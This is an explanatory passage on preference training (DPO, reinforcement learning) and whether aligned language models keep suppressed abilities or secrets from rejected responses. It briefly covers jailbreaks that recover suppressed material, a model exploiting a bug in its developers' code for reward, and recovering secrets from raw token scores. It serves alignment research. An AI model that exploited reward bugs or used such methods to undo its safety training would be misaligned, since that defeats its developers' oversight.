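# What aligned language models retain about the outputs they were trained against

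## What it means to train against an output, and what could remain

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by predicting what comes next. Companies that turn one into an assistant finish its training with alignment, which shapes its behavior toward stated human goals. Much of alignment uses examples of bad replies, such as insults, falsehoods, or instructions for something dangerous. Training presents such a reply and adjusts the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, to make the model less likely to write it. This usually works, and the finished model seldom writes the reply. But the reply, or the ability to produce it, may still be in the weights. Whether it is affects how easily a clever prompt or a little extra training could undo the alignment, and whether private data are safe among the bad examples.

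### From next-token prediction to preference pairs

A model handles text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the prompt and any response tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Such products become tiny, so researchers use the log-probability, the natural logarithm of the probability, which turns the product into a sum. A fall of 1 in log-probability divides the probability by about 2.7, and a fall of 10 divides it by about 22,000.

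Most of what a model can do comes from pretraining. The model repeatedly predicts the next token in a large text collection, and training adjusts its weights to reduce the error (Türkoğlu, 2026, *Large Language Models*). Training treats every text in the collection as something to imitate, so a forum rant makes rants more probable, just as an encyclopedia article makes encyclopedic prose more probable.

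In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model prompts with good answers, and it learns to predict the answers. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of the question "What is the capital of France?" A model fresh from pretraining may continue with more questions about capitals, while a fine-tuned model replies that the capital is Paris. Through this stage, the model has only had text to imitate. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) points out that examples of what to avoid come in the final stage.

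The outputs a model is trained against often come from preference pairs. Each pair has one prompt and two responses, which a person or another model has ranked as chosen and rejected. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI used such comparisons indirectly to train InstructGPT. OpenAI first trained a separate reward model to predict the rankings, then trained the language model to get high scores from it.

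In a made-up training pair, a user asks an office assistant to write to Dana, who cannot get into the shared printer. The chosen response is a courteous note that sends Dana to the help desk. The rejected response calls Dana a useless idiot and gives the printer password as "tqzvbrkm". The model could already write the insult, because pretraining text is full of insults. But it could have learned the password only from this pair, because somebody invented it while writing the pair and it occurs nowhere else in the training data.

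### The DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train on pairs like this without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) computes a loss, a number that training tries to reduce, for each pair:

loss = −log σ( β [ log( π(c|x) / π₀(c|x) ) − log( π(r|x) / π₀(r|x) ) ] )

Here x is the prompt, c the chosen response and r the rejected one. π(c|x) is the probability that the model in training gives the chosen response, and π₀(c|x) is the probability under the reference model, a frozen copy from before preference training. Each inner logarithm is a log-ratio, the log-probability of a response under the model in training minus its log-probability under the reference model. It measures how far training has moved the response's log-probability. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between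 0 and 1. The positive constant β sets how strongly the method holds the model near the reference model. With a larger β, a smaller gap between the two log-ratios is enough to lower the loss. Training averages the loss over all pairs.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reference model gives the courteous note a log-probability of −20 and the insulting one −60. At the start of training, both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. Later, the model being trained gives the courteous note −22 and the insulting one −80, so the log-ratios are −2 and −20, a gap of 18. Multiplying the gap by a β of 0.1 gives 1.8. σ(1.8) is 0.86, so the loss has dropped to 0.15.

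The courteous note became about seven times less likely, but the loss still improved because it depends only on the gap. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this drop in the likelihood of chosen responses "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment*.

The pressure on the rejected response also weakens as training succeeds. Each step pushes toward a wider gap between the two log-ratios, weighted by how wrongly the model still ranks the pair. In the example, this weight falls from 0.5 to about 0.14.

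DPO's starting point is a trade-off between earning reward and staying close to the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues derive the exact solution, in which R is the reward, y any response and Z(x) a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1:

best π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp( R(x,y) / β ) / Z(x)

The ideal model is the reference model with its probabilities rescaled. A bad response keeps some fraction of its original probability as long as its reward is finite. Real training can go past this ideal, because the loss on a pair keeps shrinking, ever more slowly, as the gap between the two responses widens. But the recipe rescales the probabilities of outputs, and no term in it refers to what the weights contain.

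### Reinforcement learning, and where the rejected text comes from

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a reward model or an automatic check scores them. An answer's advantage is its reward minus a baseline, which in one common method is the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt. The update multiplies the gradient of the answer's log-probability by the advantage, so a negative advantage makes the answer less likely. With that baseline, if three of four answers score 1 and the last scores 0, the first three each have an advantage of one third and the last has −1. Because the baseline depends on the other answers, training can make a passable answer less likely when the others are better. Proximal policy optimization, the algorithm used to train InstructGPT, also limits the decrease. As Lambert explains, it stops updating on a penalized token once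 the token's probability has fallen by a set fraction since the model produced the batch. A negative update is any training step, in DPO or reinforcement learning, that lowers the probability of a given text.

On-policy data are responses that the model in training has just produced. Off-policy data come from elsewhere, such as another model, a person or an old dataset. Lambert notes that reinforcement learning researchers call data on-policy only if they come from the current version of the model, while researchers working on preference tuning also count text from the checkpoint at which preference training began.

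DPO can use either kind. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a fully open model family trained with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. The DPO data include 125,000 pairs. In these pairs, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the chosen response comes from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the far smaller Qwen3-0.6B. Olmo 3 generated none of those rejected responses and might never have done so.

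*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM* (2025) reports that, across 2,000 prompts, the starting models gave the on-policy response a higher probability than the off-policy one in 84.3% to 96.5% of cases, depending on the model. So a negative update on on-policy text mostly acts on text the model was already likely to write. The model would hardly have produced "tqzvbrkm" by itself, since the chance of guessing eight random letters is about one in 209 billion. New content like this normally has to come from outside the model.

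One exception is a model that acts in an environment, because it can discover something and then write it down. In *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, Roger (2023) imagines a model that finds a bug in its developers' own code and exploits it for reward. The developers cannot patch the bug, so they give that behavior the lowest possible reward. The penalized text is on-policy, but its content is still new. This route probably matters more now than it did in 2023, since reinforcement learning takes a growing share of the compute used to train leading models.

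### Three things that could remain

After training on the printer pair, the model might still be able to insult Dana. Training may have removed this prior ability (one the model had before alignment) from the weights, or only suppressed it, so that the model still has it but doesn't show it. Removal was not the aim of much of this training. Rafailov and colleagues want a coding assistant to understand common programming mistakes so that it can correct them, and a chatbot to be aware of a popular misconception without asserting it. They describe the task as selecting desired behavior from a model's wide knowledge and abilities, which leaves the rest of the knowledge in place.

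The model might also have learned the password. A negative update is computed from the text it discourages, so information about that text can end up in the weights. Roger calls this negative knowledge, meaning what a model learned only from text it was trained not to produce. This would be stranger than a surviving insult, because the safety training itself would have added the content. Roger found a small effect of this kind in an experiment with random passwords, and distinguishes it from what jailbreaks bring out. Jailbreaks are prompts that get around a model's training, and they mostly retrieve material the model could have produced before it learned to be harmless. A jailbreak that makes the assistant insult Dana is therefore good evidence of suppression, but not evidence about whether the model learned the password.

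A model might also still recognize an output it no longer produces. It might never write "tqzvbrkm" in any context and still treat it differently from every other string of eight letters, for instance by giving it a probability far below chance. Roger points out that this could reveal the secret, because a user who can see the model's raw token scores could look for abnormally low ones. Recognition can also extend to a whole type of text. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* finds that, during a critical phase of training, one more negative example can improve a model's accuracy ten times as much as one more positive example, and suggests that negative examples improve the model's ability to discriminate. With DPO, anyone who has both the trained model and the reference model can compute an implicit reward for any response, equal to β times the log-ratio, and use it as a recognizer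 of sorts. Recognizing one invented password would be strong evidence that the model retained something from the rejected responses, but recognizing insults is weak evidence, because a pretrained model can presumably already tell an insult from a courtesy.

### Why a refusal or a low probability settles none of them

A model that has memorized the printer password and a model that never saw it can give the same refusal when asked for it, because both have learned to decline such requests. When a model refuses to write an insult, we can infer that refusing was a likely response to that prompt, but not what the model would write in a scene for a play or whether it would flag the insult in somebody else's draft.

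Low probability has the same problem as evidence, although it looks more solid. Training lowered the log-probability of the insulting note from −60 to −80. The eight letters of the password, at a chance of 1 in 26 each, accounted for about −26 of the original −60, and the remaining words for −34. The total would be −80 whether the drop of 20 was entirely in the opening words or entirely in the password. If it was in the opening words, the model is much less likely to begin such a note, but just as likely as before to finish one that somebody else has begun. If it was in the password, which would then have gone from −26 to −46, the model has learned to single out this exact string.

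A model gives a low probability to any password it has never seen, so the raw figure means little without an unexposed control, a comparable model that never saw the content. For the printer pair, the control could be a copy that went through the same training with a different invented password in the rejected response. If the trained model gives "tqzvbrkm" a log-probability of −46 and the control gives it −45, both have probably just become less likely to give out passwords. If the control gives it −26, the trained model has kept something about the string. The reference model cannot fully replace this control, because alignment changes many habits at once, including how readily a model writes passwords of any kind. Tests that use further training also need the control. A model that picks up the password after a few more examples may be recovering it or learning it for the first time, and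 only a comparison with the control's speed can distinguish the two.

The control is weaker for insults because they appear throughout the pretraining text. Researchers can withhold the rejected responses to see what those changed, but they cannot produce a fluent model that was never trained on insults.

Each kind of evidence therefore answers only part of the question. Likelihood measurements show how much training changed a response's probability and, with a control, whether the model recognizes the response. Experiments that plant invented content in rejected responses can test for negative knowledge, because the model had no other source for that content. Researchers can test recognition by trying to infer from a finished model which pairs it was trained on. Studies of internals can show that a model that refuses still has a prior ability or the means of recognizing bad text. Unlearning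 experiments, which try to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain data, start with content the model is known to hold, so they are the best place to tell suppression from removal. Further training of an aligned model mainly tests whether a prior ability survived.

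## Theory: what lowering a response's probability does to a model

Each weight in a language model helps produce many texts, so a training step that makes the insulting note to Dana less likely also changes the probability of other responses. Most of the theory of preference training is about predicting these side effects, especially which responses gain the probability that a rejected response loses. It is less informative about what the weights still contain, though it narrows the possibilities.

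### The gradient of the DPO loss

Let m be the gap between the two log-ratios, so that the loss on a pair is −log σ(βm). The gradient, ∇, lists the slope of a quantity with respect to every weight, and training moves the weights a small distance against the gradient of the loss. The slope of −log σ(u) is −(1 − σ(u)). The reference model never changes, so its terms have no slope and drop out:

∇loss = −β · (1 − σ(βm)) · [ ∇log π(c|x) − ∇log π(r|x) ]

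One term in the bracket pushes the chosen response's probability up, and the other pushes the rejected response's probability down. Both have the same weight, 1 − σ(βm), which starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the gap m widens.

Suppose β = 0.1 and the chosen response falls by 2 in log-probability while the rejected one falls by 10. Then m is 8, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.371, and the weight falls to 0.31. Because the loss depends only on the gap, it would be the same if the chosen response rose by 4 and the rejected one fell by 4, or if they fell by 92 and 100 respectively. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that training can keep improving the objective by driving the rejected response's probability toward zero, whatever happens to the chosen one. If both become less likely, other responses must become more likely, and no term in the loss controls which ones.

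Whether both responses become less likely depends on how much their gradients overlap. If g_c and g_r are the two gradients in the bracket, a small step changes the log-probability of the chosen response in proportion to ‖g_c‖² − g_c·g_r, and that of the rejected response in proportion to g_c·g_r − ‖g_r‖². The gap widens unless the gradients are equal, because the first change minus the second is proportional to ‖g_c − g_r‖². But both responses become less likely if the overlap g_c·g_r is larger than ‖g_c‖² and smaller than ‖g_r‖². *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) calls this gradient entanglement and finds that the overlap grows as the two responses share more similar tokens. The effect also varies within a response. Where the two responses have contrasting tokens in a similar context, the chosen token tends to gain probability, while the tokens after it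 can lose probability.

### One negative update on a softmax

Before writing each token, the model computes a score, the logit z, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The log-probability of a token y is z_y − log Σ_j exp(z_j), where z_i is the logit of token i and p_i is its probability. Its derivative is 1 − p_y with respect to z_y and −p_i with respect to any other logit z_i. A negative update with step size η subtracts η times these derivatives from the logits. This lowers z_y by η(1 − p_y) and raises every other z_i by η·p_i, so the logits of the other tokens that were already likely increase the most.

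Suppose there are four tokens, A to D, and training takes one step of size 1 directly on the logits.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Logit change, pushing down D | +0.70 | +0.20 | +0.09 | −0.99 |
| Resulting probability | 0.803 | 0.139 | 0.056 | 0.002 |
| Logit change, pushing down A | −0.30 | +0.20 | +0.09 | +0.01 |
| Resulting probability | 0.595 | 0.280 | 0.113 | 0.012 |

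Pushing down D lowers its probability by only 0.008, yet A's probability rises by 0.103. The rest of A's gain comes from B and C, which the step did not target. When the step pushes down A instead, the other three tokens all gain probability.

For a very small step, one condition covers both cases. A token i other than y gains if

p_i > Σ_j p_j² − p_y

The sum of the squared probabilities, which measures how concentrated the distribution is, is 0.538 here. Lowering D's probability raises only the tokens whose probability is above a threshold of 0.528, and A is the only one. If A's probability is lowered instead, the threshold is negative, so every other token gains.

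Ren and Sutherland (2025) named this the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. They prove that the penalized token's probability always falls and that the probability of the most likely remaining token always rises. If the distribution is flat, the lost probability spreads evenly over the remaining tokens. As the distribution becomes more concentrated and the penalized token less likely, the other tokens lose more probability to the most likely one. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduces this kind of redistribution in ordinary logistic regression, so it doesn't require DPO or language.

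Ren and Sutherland use this to explain why off-policy rejected text affects a model differently from on-policy rejected text. In a simulation with 50 classes, their model was fairly confident in classes 5 to 11. When they pushed down class 11, the most likely one, the probability moved to classes 6, 9 and 10, and the others hardly changed. This resembles on-policy training, where the rejected response is something the model was likely to write. When they pushed down class 42, with a probability of about 1 in 100,000, class 11 gained probability and every other class lost it, including 6, 9 and 10. Off-policy rejected text often lies in a low-probability region like this.

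"Off-policy" is a rough label, though, because conditions vary from token to token. In the printer note, a model that would normally write something courteous gives "useless" a tiny probability, so pushing that word down moves probability to the courteous word the model already favors. There is no such favorite for the password "tqzvbrkm" if the model writes it one letter at a time and gives all 26 letters equal probability. A step of size 1 then lowers the right letter from 3.8% to 1.5% and raises each of the other 25 by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

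Negative updates also lack the self-limiting effect of positive ones, because the push on a token is 1 − p_y, which shrinks as the token becomes more likely and grows toward 1 as it becomes less likely. In the table, the same step size cuts D's log-probability by 1.55 and A's by only 0.16. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes this through the residual, the difference between the model's probabilities and a target that puts all probability on y. Positive updates shrink the residual, while negative updates expand it, fastest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply. In DPO, the weight 1 − σ(βm) is the main restraint on negative updates.

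Some papers overstate how large DPO's parameter updates become as the rejected response's probability approaches zero. *3D-Properties* (2024) calculates the slope of the DPO loss with respect to the two probabilities and finds that the slope for the rejected response is π(c|x)/π(r|x) times the slope for the chosen one. This ratio grows without bound as the rejected response's probability approaches zero, and *InfoPO* (2025) concludes that the parameter update becomes very large too. But training adjusts weights rather than probabilities, and the slope of a token's log-probability with respect to any logit never exceeds 1 in size. The factor by which DPO scales each update also goes to zero as the rejected response's probability does. The argument is still correct that the push on a chosen token fades as the token nears certainty, while the push on a rejected token does not fade in the same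 way.

A negative update also leaves much of the old distribution in place. It multiplies the ratio between the probabilities of two other tokens, i and j, by exp(η(p_i − p_j)), which is almost 1 if both are rare. Even for B and C, which are not rare, the ratio only rises from 2.2 to 2.5. The model still ranks the alternatives in the same order but puts more probability on the most likely one. This fits suppression better than removal, but it describes one prediction in one context, which is not enough to establish what the weights hold.

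### How the update reaches other responses

To follow an update from one text to another, Ren and Sutherland split its effect into three terms. Let u be the text used for training and o any text whose probability we want to track. For a small step of size η,

change in log π(o) ≈ −η · A(o) · K(o,u) · G(u)

G is the gap between the model's prediction and the training target, and it determines the update's direction and strength. For ordinary fine-tuning, it is the vector of probabilities minus a vector with a 1 at the target token and 0 elsewhere. DPO has one such term for the chosen response and one for the rejected response, multiplies both by β and the weight, and subtracts the rejected term's effect from the chosen term's.

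K is the empirical neural tangent kernel. It measures how much a change to the weights that affects the logits for o also affects the logits for u. In a classifier of handwritten digits, for example, training on a 4 also makes the label "4" more likely for a 9, because the model treats the two images as similar.

The term A converts changes in logits into changes in log-probability. It subtracts the average logit change, weighted by the model's current probabilities, from each logit's change because the probabilities must still sum to 1.

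The formula describes one training step. To extend it over a whole training run, Ren and Sutherland assume that the relative influence of one text on others stays fairly stable. The theory then predicts that lowering the probability of a rejected response also lowers the probability of its paraphrases, even if they never appear in training. Ren and Sutherland measured a fall in the probability of paraphrases, which agrees with this prediction. Squeezing adds a broader decline in the probability of responses that resemble neither the preferred response nor the rejected one.

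Squeezing alone does not explain why chosen responses lose probability. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO always pairs a negative update with a positive one. If both responses are single tokens after the same prompt and the prompt's hidden representation is fixed, the two updates' effects on the other tokens' logits cancel, so the step only raises the chosen token's logit and lowers the rejected token's. Razin and colleagues prove that the chosen response's probability never falls in this setting. In the four-token example, choosing B and rejecting D with a step of size 1 raises B from 0.20 to 0.407 and lowers A, the favorite, from 0.70 to 0.523.

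In *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) accepts the cancellation but argues that it is complete only at the first token. After that, the two responses differ, so the model predicts their next tokens from different contexts. He tested this with a model that predicts each of 16 tokens from the previous one. Positive updates alone flattened its distributions, because each one raised the probability of a different token. Paired updates on random positive and negative sequences made the distributions more concentrated. He attributes this to the negative updates, which lower different tokens but all push probability toward the same high-probability ones. The experiment shows that squeezing can still occur when updates are paired. But it used fixed representations and random sequences, so it cannot show how much squeezing contributes in a real model.

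The same concerns apply to reinforcement learning. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) studies a method that scores each answer relative to other answers to the same prompt. Its theorem shows that wrong answers can slow the rise in the probability of correct ones, or even reverse it. The effect is worse when the model gives the wrong answers a low probability or represents them much like the correct ones.

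### Why similar responses fall together

Razin and colleagues analyze the role of similarity mathematically. A language model turns the text so far into a vector, the hidden embedding h. Each token z in the vocabulary has its own vector, the unembedding W_z, and the token's logit is the dot product W_z·h. In a real network, all hidden embeddings come from the same weights. To make the mathematics tractable, they treat each hidden embedding as a free vector that training can adjust directly, along with the unembeddings. They also assume that the training steps are infinitely small.

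With single-token responses, the gap between the two log-probabilities is (W_c − W_r)·h. To widen it, training moves h in the direction W_c − W_r. This changes the logit of every token z in proportion to W_z·(W_c − W_r), whether or not z was in the pair. Razin and colleagues' first theorem states that the chosen token's log-probability changes more negatively the larger this quantity is:

W_c·W_r + Σ_z π(z|x) · W_z·(W_c − W_r)

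The sum covers all tokens except the chosen and rejected ones. The first term measures how similar those two tokens are. The second term is large when other likely tokens lie in the direction of the update.

An invented example in two dimensions shows what can go wrong. The first coordinate stands for negation and the second for plainness. "No" is (2, 1), "Never" is (3, 0) and "Yes" is (−2, 1). Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves h in the direction (−1, 1). The logit of "No" changes by −1, that of "Never" by −3 and that of "Yes" by +3. The gap between "No" and "Never" widens as intended, but "Yes" gains most. This happens because "Never" is the stronger negation, so moving h away from it also moves h away from negation. Razin and colleagues observed this shift in small models. The theorem does not make it inevitable, because adjusting the unembeddings adds terms that push the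 chosen token up.

Squeezing favors whichever token was already most likely, whereas under Razin and colleagues' second theorem, the tokens that gain most in log-probability are those best aligned with W_c − W_r, however unlikely they were at the start.

For longer responses, a third theorem adds dot products between the hidden embeddings of the two responses, position by position, and subtracts those within the chosen response. Each product has a coefficient between −2 and 2. Since the coefficients were mostly positive in the models and datasets they examined, Razin and colleagues set them all to 1. This gives the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score:

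CHES(c, r) = H_c·H_r − ‖H_c‖²

H_c is the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the chosen response, and H_r is the same sum for the rejected response. A higher score predicts more likelihood displacement. The formula has the same form as the overlap condition from the DPO gradient, g_c·g_r − ‖g_c‖², but uses summed embeddings instead of full gradients. Because nearly all the dot products are positive in current models, a long rejected response tends to raise the score. A length-normalized version corrects for this by dividing the first term by the product of the two responses' lengths and the second by the square of the chosen response's length.

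The theorems describe the change at one instant and leave out the network's architecture. For long responses, they also give no simple rule for which other responses become more likely. They do suggest a risk for safety training. If both responses in a pair are refusals, lowering the probability of one can also lower that of the other, and the lost probability may go to compliance with the harmful request, as happened in Razin and colleagues' experiments, where refusal rates dropped. This training did not teach the model to comply, so the model must already have had that ability.

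Changing the loss can keep the chosen response's probability from falling. DPO penalizes a model for moving away from the reference model, and the penalty can be written as a function of the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) finds that this function must have its minimum at a ratio of at least 1 to mitigate displacement. DPO's usual penalty, t log t, has its minimum at about 0.37. The condition is necessary but not proven sufficient, and it concerns ideal solutions, not the path of training. A simpler remedy is to add a term that rewards the model for imitating the chosen response. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), adding such a term kept the chosen response's implicit reward close to zero, but the rejected one's still fell to −14.2.

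To reduce squeezing, Ren and Sutherland propose fine-tuning the model to imitate both responses before running DPO, so that the rejected response no longer starts with a very low probability. This works, but it also changes what the model retains. A model trained this way on the printer pair would have been trained to write "tqzvbrkm" before being trained to avoid it, so its knowledge of the password would no longer count as negative knowledge.

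### Does avoiding a string require storing it?

Roger worries that a model trained not to exploit a bug might memorize the bug to avoid using it again. For example, to give the password "tqzvbrkm" a lower probability than every other string of eight letters, the model must compute something different for that string. Singling out one of the 209 billion possible strings takes about 38 bits of information, and after training that information can only be in the weights. The training update can supply it because, at each position, the update pushes down the probability of the one letter that the password contains there.

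The opposing argument is that the model need not single out the string. DPO compares whole responses, and the insulting note differs from the courteous one in many ways. The model can widen the gap between them by becoming less hostile or less willing to give out passwords, and neither change requires learning these eight letters. If a dataset contains a thousand hostile notes with a thousand different passwords, every pair strengthens the general change, but only one pair supports learning any particular password. Once the general change has opened a gap of 50 in log-probability, with β = 0.1, the weight on the pair has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.007, which leaves little pressure to learn the letters. Ren and Sutherland's K term provides a mechanism for the general change, since it carries each negative update over to similar texts.

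Which argument applies depends largely on whether some general feature separates the chosen response from the rejected one. In the printer pair, tone easily separates them. If the two notes were identical except for the password, the model would have to learn something about the strings themselves. Roger's experiment is close to this case because it sets random passwords against the passwords to avoid, so it is a good test of whether negative knowledge is possible but a poor guide to how often ordinary preference data produces it. The opposing argument shows only that storage is unnecessary. Storage could still happen, because early updates, made while the weight is still high, also affect the probabilities of individual letters.

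Even if the model stores the string, it may not be able to generate it. In *LLMs sometimes generate purely negatively reinforced text*, a post on the same experiment, Roger notes that if the string is stored in the unembedding layer, the last step before the logits, the model cannot recover it in other contexts. If earlier layers detect the string and later ones raise or lower its probability, a different prompt could reverse the later layers' effect. He therefore froze the second half of the network while the model learned what to avoid.

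The two arguments predict different results for paraphrases and unrelated prompts:

| Test | The model stored the string | The model lowered a general feature |
|---|---|---|
| A paraphrase of the insult, without the password | Little change | Falls nearly as much as the original |
| The same note with another password | Falls less than the original | Falls as much as the original |
| An insult after an unrelated prompt | Little change | Falls if the feature is active there too |
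| "tqzvbrkm" after an unrelated prompt | May be unusually unlikely or likely for a random string | No different from other random strings |

The last row is uncertain because a stored string might affect the model only in its original context, and an unrelated prompt would then show no effect. The first row needs a comparison because squeezing lowers the probability of most responses. A drop in the probability of paraphrases supports the general feature only if it is larger than the drop for unrelated text that was about as unlikely to begin with.

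A model may also learn both a general change and one specific to the rejected text. In Ren and Sutherland's measurements, the probability of paraphrases of rejected responses fell, but more slowly than that of the rejected responses themselves. Both changes together would produce this pattern, though the specific one could involve common phrases rather than a stored copy. Comparing the password with other random strings in the same note is a cleaner test, because the tone and surrounding wording stay the same.

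A reader's comment on Roger's post suggests another way to combine the two. The model may learn the rejected texts as a group of "things to avoid saying", which would make the whole group easier to pick out. It would then hold specific content under a general label, and training it to produce a few of these texts might bring back others.

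## Measurements of rejected responses during and after training

Researchers track how preference training affects rejected responses by computing, at intervals during training, the log-probability the model gives to each response in a fixed set. The model doesn't have to generate anything, so the set can include responses that never appear in training. These measurements show that rejected responses become much less likely, but so do many texts that nobody rejected, and a rejected response often remains more likely than the one chosen over it.

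### Likelihood curves during DPO

Ren and Sutherland trained four Pythia models, with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and two smaller Qwen1.5 models. They used 5,000 pairs from Anthropic-HH or UltraFeedback, two public preference datasets, and tracked the responses to 500 of the training prompts. For each prompt, ChatGPT rephrased the chosen and the rejected response in two ways. Ren and Sutherland also scored answers to other questions, random English sentences and random strings of words.

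Initial fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone raised their average log-probability from about −130 to −90. Although this stage did not include the rejected responses, they also became slightly more likely at first because they resemble the chosen ones. Their likelihood fell as fine-tuning continued.

All these kinds of responses became less likely over the eight epochs of DPO that followed (an epoch is one pass through the training data). The rejected responses fell faster than their rephrasings, while the chosen responses fell more slowly than theirs. Rephrasings of rejected responses also fell faster than rephrasings of chosen ones. This last comparison is the most informative because ChatGPT wrote both sets of rephrasings and neither appeared in training. A decline common to all text cannot explain the difference, so the training must have affected texts according to their similarity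 to the chosen and rejected responses. It is less clear how much of the difference came from the negative updates, since the positive updates on chosen responses also limit the decline of their rephrasings.

To find where the probability had gone, Ren and Sutherland measured the log-probability of the model's most likely token at each position in the chosen responses. As the squeezing effect predicts, the total rose, from −113 to −63, and it rose faster than the chosen responses' own total had during fine-tuning. In a second run, they tested their remedy, which is to fine-tune on both the chosen and rejected responses before DPO. The total for the most likely tokens then fell at the start of DPO and rose more slowly afterwards, and the log-probabilities of other responses also declined more slowly. After four epochs of DPO, ChatGPT preferred this model's answers to those of the model trained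 without the remedy in 69% of comparisons, and Claude did in 60%.

*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives figures for a much longer run, in which GPT-2 Medium trained on 100 pairs for 1,000 epochs:

| Epoch | Chosen, average log-probability | Rejected, average log-probability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

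The log-probability of the rejected responses fell about three times as far as that of the chosen ones. The decline slowed from 0.76 per epoch over the first hundred epochs to 0.11 per epoch after that, because training gives a pair less weight as the gap between its chosen and rejected responses widens. The total fall of 178 does not necessarily mean the responses were erased, because it is summed over many tokens. Spread evenly over 100 tokens, it would leave each token about one sixth as likely as before.

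Training lowers the probability of some text more than other text for reasons unrelated to content. *Gradient-Gated DPO* tracked the same kinds of curves in Pythia-410M and found the most severe declines for text that was already unlikely. An invented password starts out very unlikely, so a steep fall in its probability would be weak evidence that the model had learned to recognize it.

The chosen response can end training more likely than it started. *ACPO* (2026) tracked implicit rewards, β times the log-ratio, in an image-and-text model. Under DPO, the chosen reward rose early, then declined to about +2, while the rejected reward dropped to −25. *ACPO* calls this likelihood displacement, but a positive reward means that the chosen response was still more likely than under the reference model.

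### How the loss affects the depth of the fall

*Rethinking DPO* compared four losses on a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, trained for 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback. Ordinary DPO made both the chosen and rejected responses less likely, especially the rejected ones. Adding a term that rewards imitating the chosen responses pushed their probability toward one and that of the rejected responses toward zero. A third loss, which penalizes the model when a chosen response becomes less likely than under the reference model, made chosen responses modestly more likely and rejected ones modestly less likely.

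The fourth loss, Bounded-DPO, limits how much the model can gain by lowering the rejected response's probability. It replaces that probability with a mixture of the response's probabilities under the model in training and under the reference model. With an equal mixture, lowering the rejected response's probability to zero can widen the gap by at most log 2, or 0.69, whereas ordinary DPO has no such limit. Bounded-DPO raised the probability of the chosen response and lowered that of the rejected one while staying close to the reference model. On a test of instruction following, it scored 27.15 against DPO's 25.25 with the small model, and 74.28 against 72.73 with a 7-billion-parameter model.

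So a model can benefit from preference data without making rejected responses extremely unlikely. The drop in a rejected response's probability is also a poor measure of how much the model has learned about it, because the same data produced very different drops under different losses.

### Responses outside the training data

In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3-8B and Qwen 2-7B and found that both chosen and rejected responses became less likely, on average, on held-out test data too. The models were not trained on these test responses, so the decline cannot come from a record of those particular texts. Part of the decline in training responses is therefore probably not specific to their texts either. If a trained response's probability falls further than those of similar held-out responses, only the extra decline could reflect something specific to its text.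 That difference might also let an outsider infer which pairs a model was trained on.

DPO-Shift, an alternative to DPO, multiplies the rejected response's log-ratio by a factor slightly below 1, which weakens the push against that response. Perplexity is e raised to the average negative log-probability per token. A perplexity of 19 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 19 equally likely tokens. On the chosen responses in the UltraFeedback test set, DPO gave a perplexity of 18.996, and DPO-Shift with a factor of 0.95 gave 4.475. The DPO model therefore gave each token of the chosen responses, on average, about a quarter of the probability that the DPO-Shift model did. A factor of 1.05, which strengthens the push, soon made Llama 3-8B write unreadable text.

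In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) studied how such general changes arise. For each of 64 prompts, they had GPT-4o write a chosen response, a rejected response and an independent third response. They also made a near-copy of the chosen response by swapping in synonyms and changing punctuation.

One training step on a single pair made the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. The near-copy, which was not in the pair, also became noticeably more likely, while the independent response hardly changed. When Kim and colleagues took one step on the whole batch of pairs, many chosen responses became less likely. They attribute this partly to spillover, in which an update for one pair changes the probability of similar responses in other pairs. For example, if a polite but unhelpful note is the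 rejected response in another pair in the printer dataset, making it less likely could also make the courteous note to Dana less likely.

Spillover between pairs cannot be the whole explanation, because chosen responses can become less likely even when the training data consist of one pair.

### Where the lost probability goes

Razin and colleagues showed this in 2024 using prompts that each contained a statement. The model had to answer with a single token whether it agreed. After a round of fine-tuning on the chosen tokens, they ran DPO on one random prompt with one pair of tokens. They repeated each experiment ten times with different prompts. The table gives the average starting probability of the chosen token and the probability after its largest drop during training.

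| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Another form of "no"; several forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Other forms of "no"; "yes" and "Yeah" |
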